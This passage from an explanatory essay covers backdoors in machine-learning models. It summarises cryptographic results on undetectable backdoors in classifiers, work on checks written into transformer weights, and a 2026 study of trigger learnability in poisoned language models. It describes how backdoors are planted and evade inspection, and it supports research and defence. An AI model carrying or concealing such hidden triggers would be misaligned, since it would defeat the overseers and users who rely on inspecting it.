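Some bots obey only signed commands, and theoretical work has applied the same idea to machine learning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In its example, a bank wants a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

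They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove two main results, which differ in what the client may examine and in what an outsider can learn from seeing the backdoor in use.

| | First theorem | Second theorem |
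|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any training procedure for a classifier | One procedure, which builds a network with a single hidden layer from random features |
| Assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case |
| What the client may examine | The model's answers to any inputs | The complete model, including its weights |
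| Guarantee | No efficient test can tell the models apart | No efficient test can tell the models apart |
| An outsider who sees altered inputs | Still can't make new ones | Can alter any other input the same way |

A one-way function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist, so the first theorem rests on a very mild assumption. The second needs a stronger one, but cryptographers also rely on it, for schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. It also limits how much the attacker has to change. For an input with *d* numbers, the attacker alters at most about *d*^ε of them, where ε can be any positive constant. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, that would be about four. (The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, so this is only an illustration.)

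The first theorem is the closer match to signed commands. As with the xz backdoor, seeing a valid command doesn't let anyone make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a client who can read the whole model can't efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original. However, they don't try to hide the backdoor from such a client, so a defender who reads the model might notice the mechanism and reject the model without being able to trigger it.

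With the second theorem, the client can examine everything and still not know whether there is a backdoor. But a defender who catches one altered input can learn how to alter others, much as an analyst can reuse a recorded password. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor for an ordinary training procedure can both stay hidden under full inspection and prevent a defender from learning this way.

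Even a well-executed search that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that a model is clean. The theorems concern classifiers, however, so the result is less sweeping in practice. The second covers only a simple type of network, and its proof doesn't extend to further training. Large language models have a different structure and go through many rounds of training. But the first theorem's approach isn't limited to simple networks. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

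### What poisoned examples can and can't hide

Most backdoors studied in language models come from poisoned training examples, not hand-written weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such backdoors can't have the secrecy of a cryptographic signature.

The attacker has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers, labels a set of examples according to the rule, and trains the model on them. If the model then responds correctly to new inputs, it has learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail. This argument assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels, and that the defender's examples come from the same source as the attacker's.

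Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the model had to respond if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by its own secret multiplier, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The model had to respond if that remainder was at least 512. There are 2^160 possible sets of multipliers.

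With the largest training set, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy on the easy rule, and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models scored between 48% and 51%, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models still separated their own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The experiment is consistent with the argument, but it can't show that every rule behaves like one of these two.

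The requirement for labelled examples is a problem because a defender with a dormant model usually has none. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide them and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. One experiment measured this difficulty using models that had to respond only if a prompt contained all of a set of strings, and whose training included prompts with some of the strings missing. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model responded.

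With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search tool also had to be given the hidden response in advance, as zxsimon's did, and a defender who has never seen the backdoor at work would first have to discover that response.
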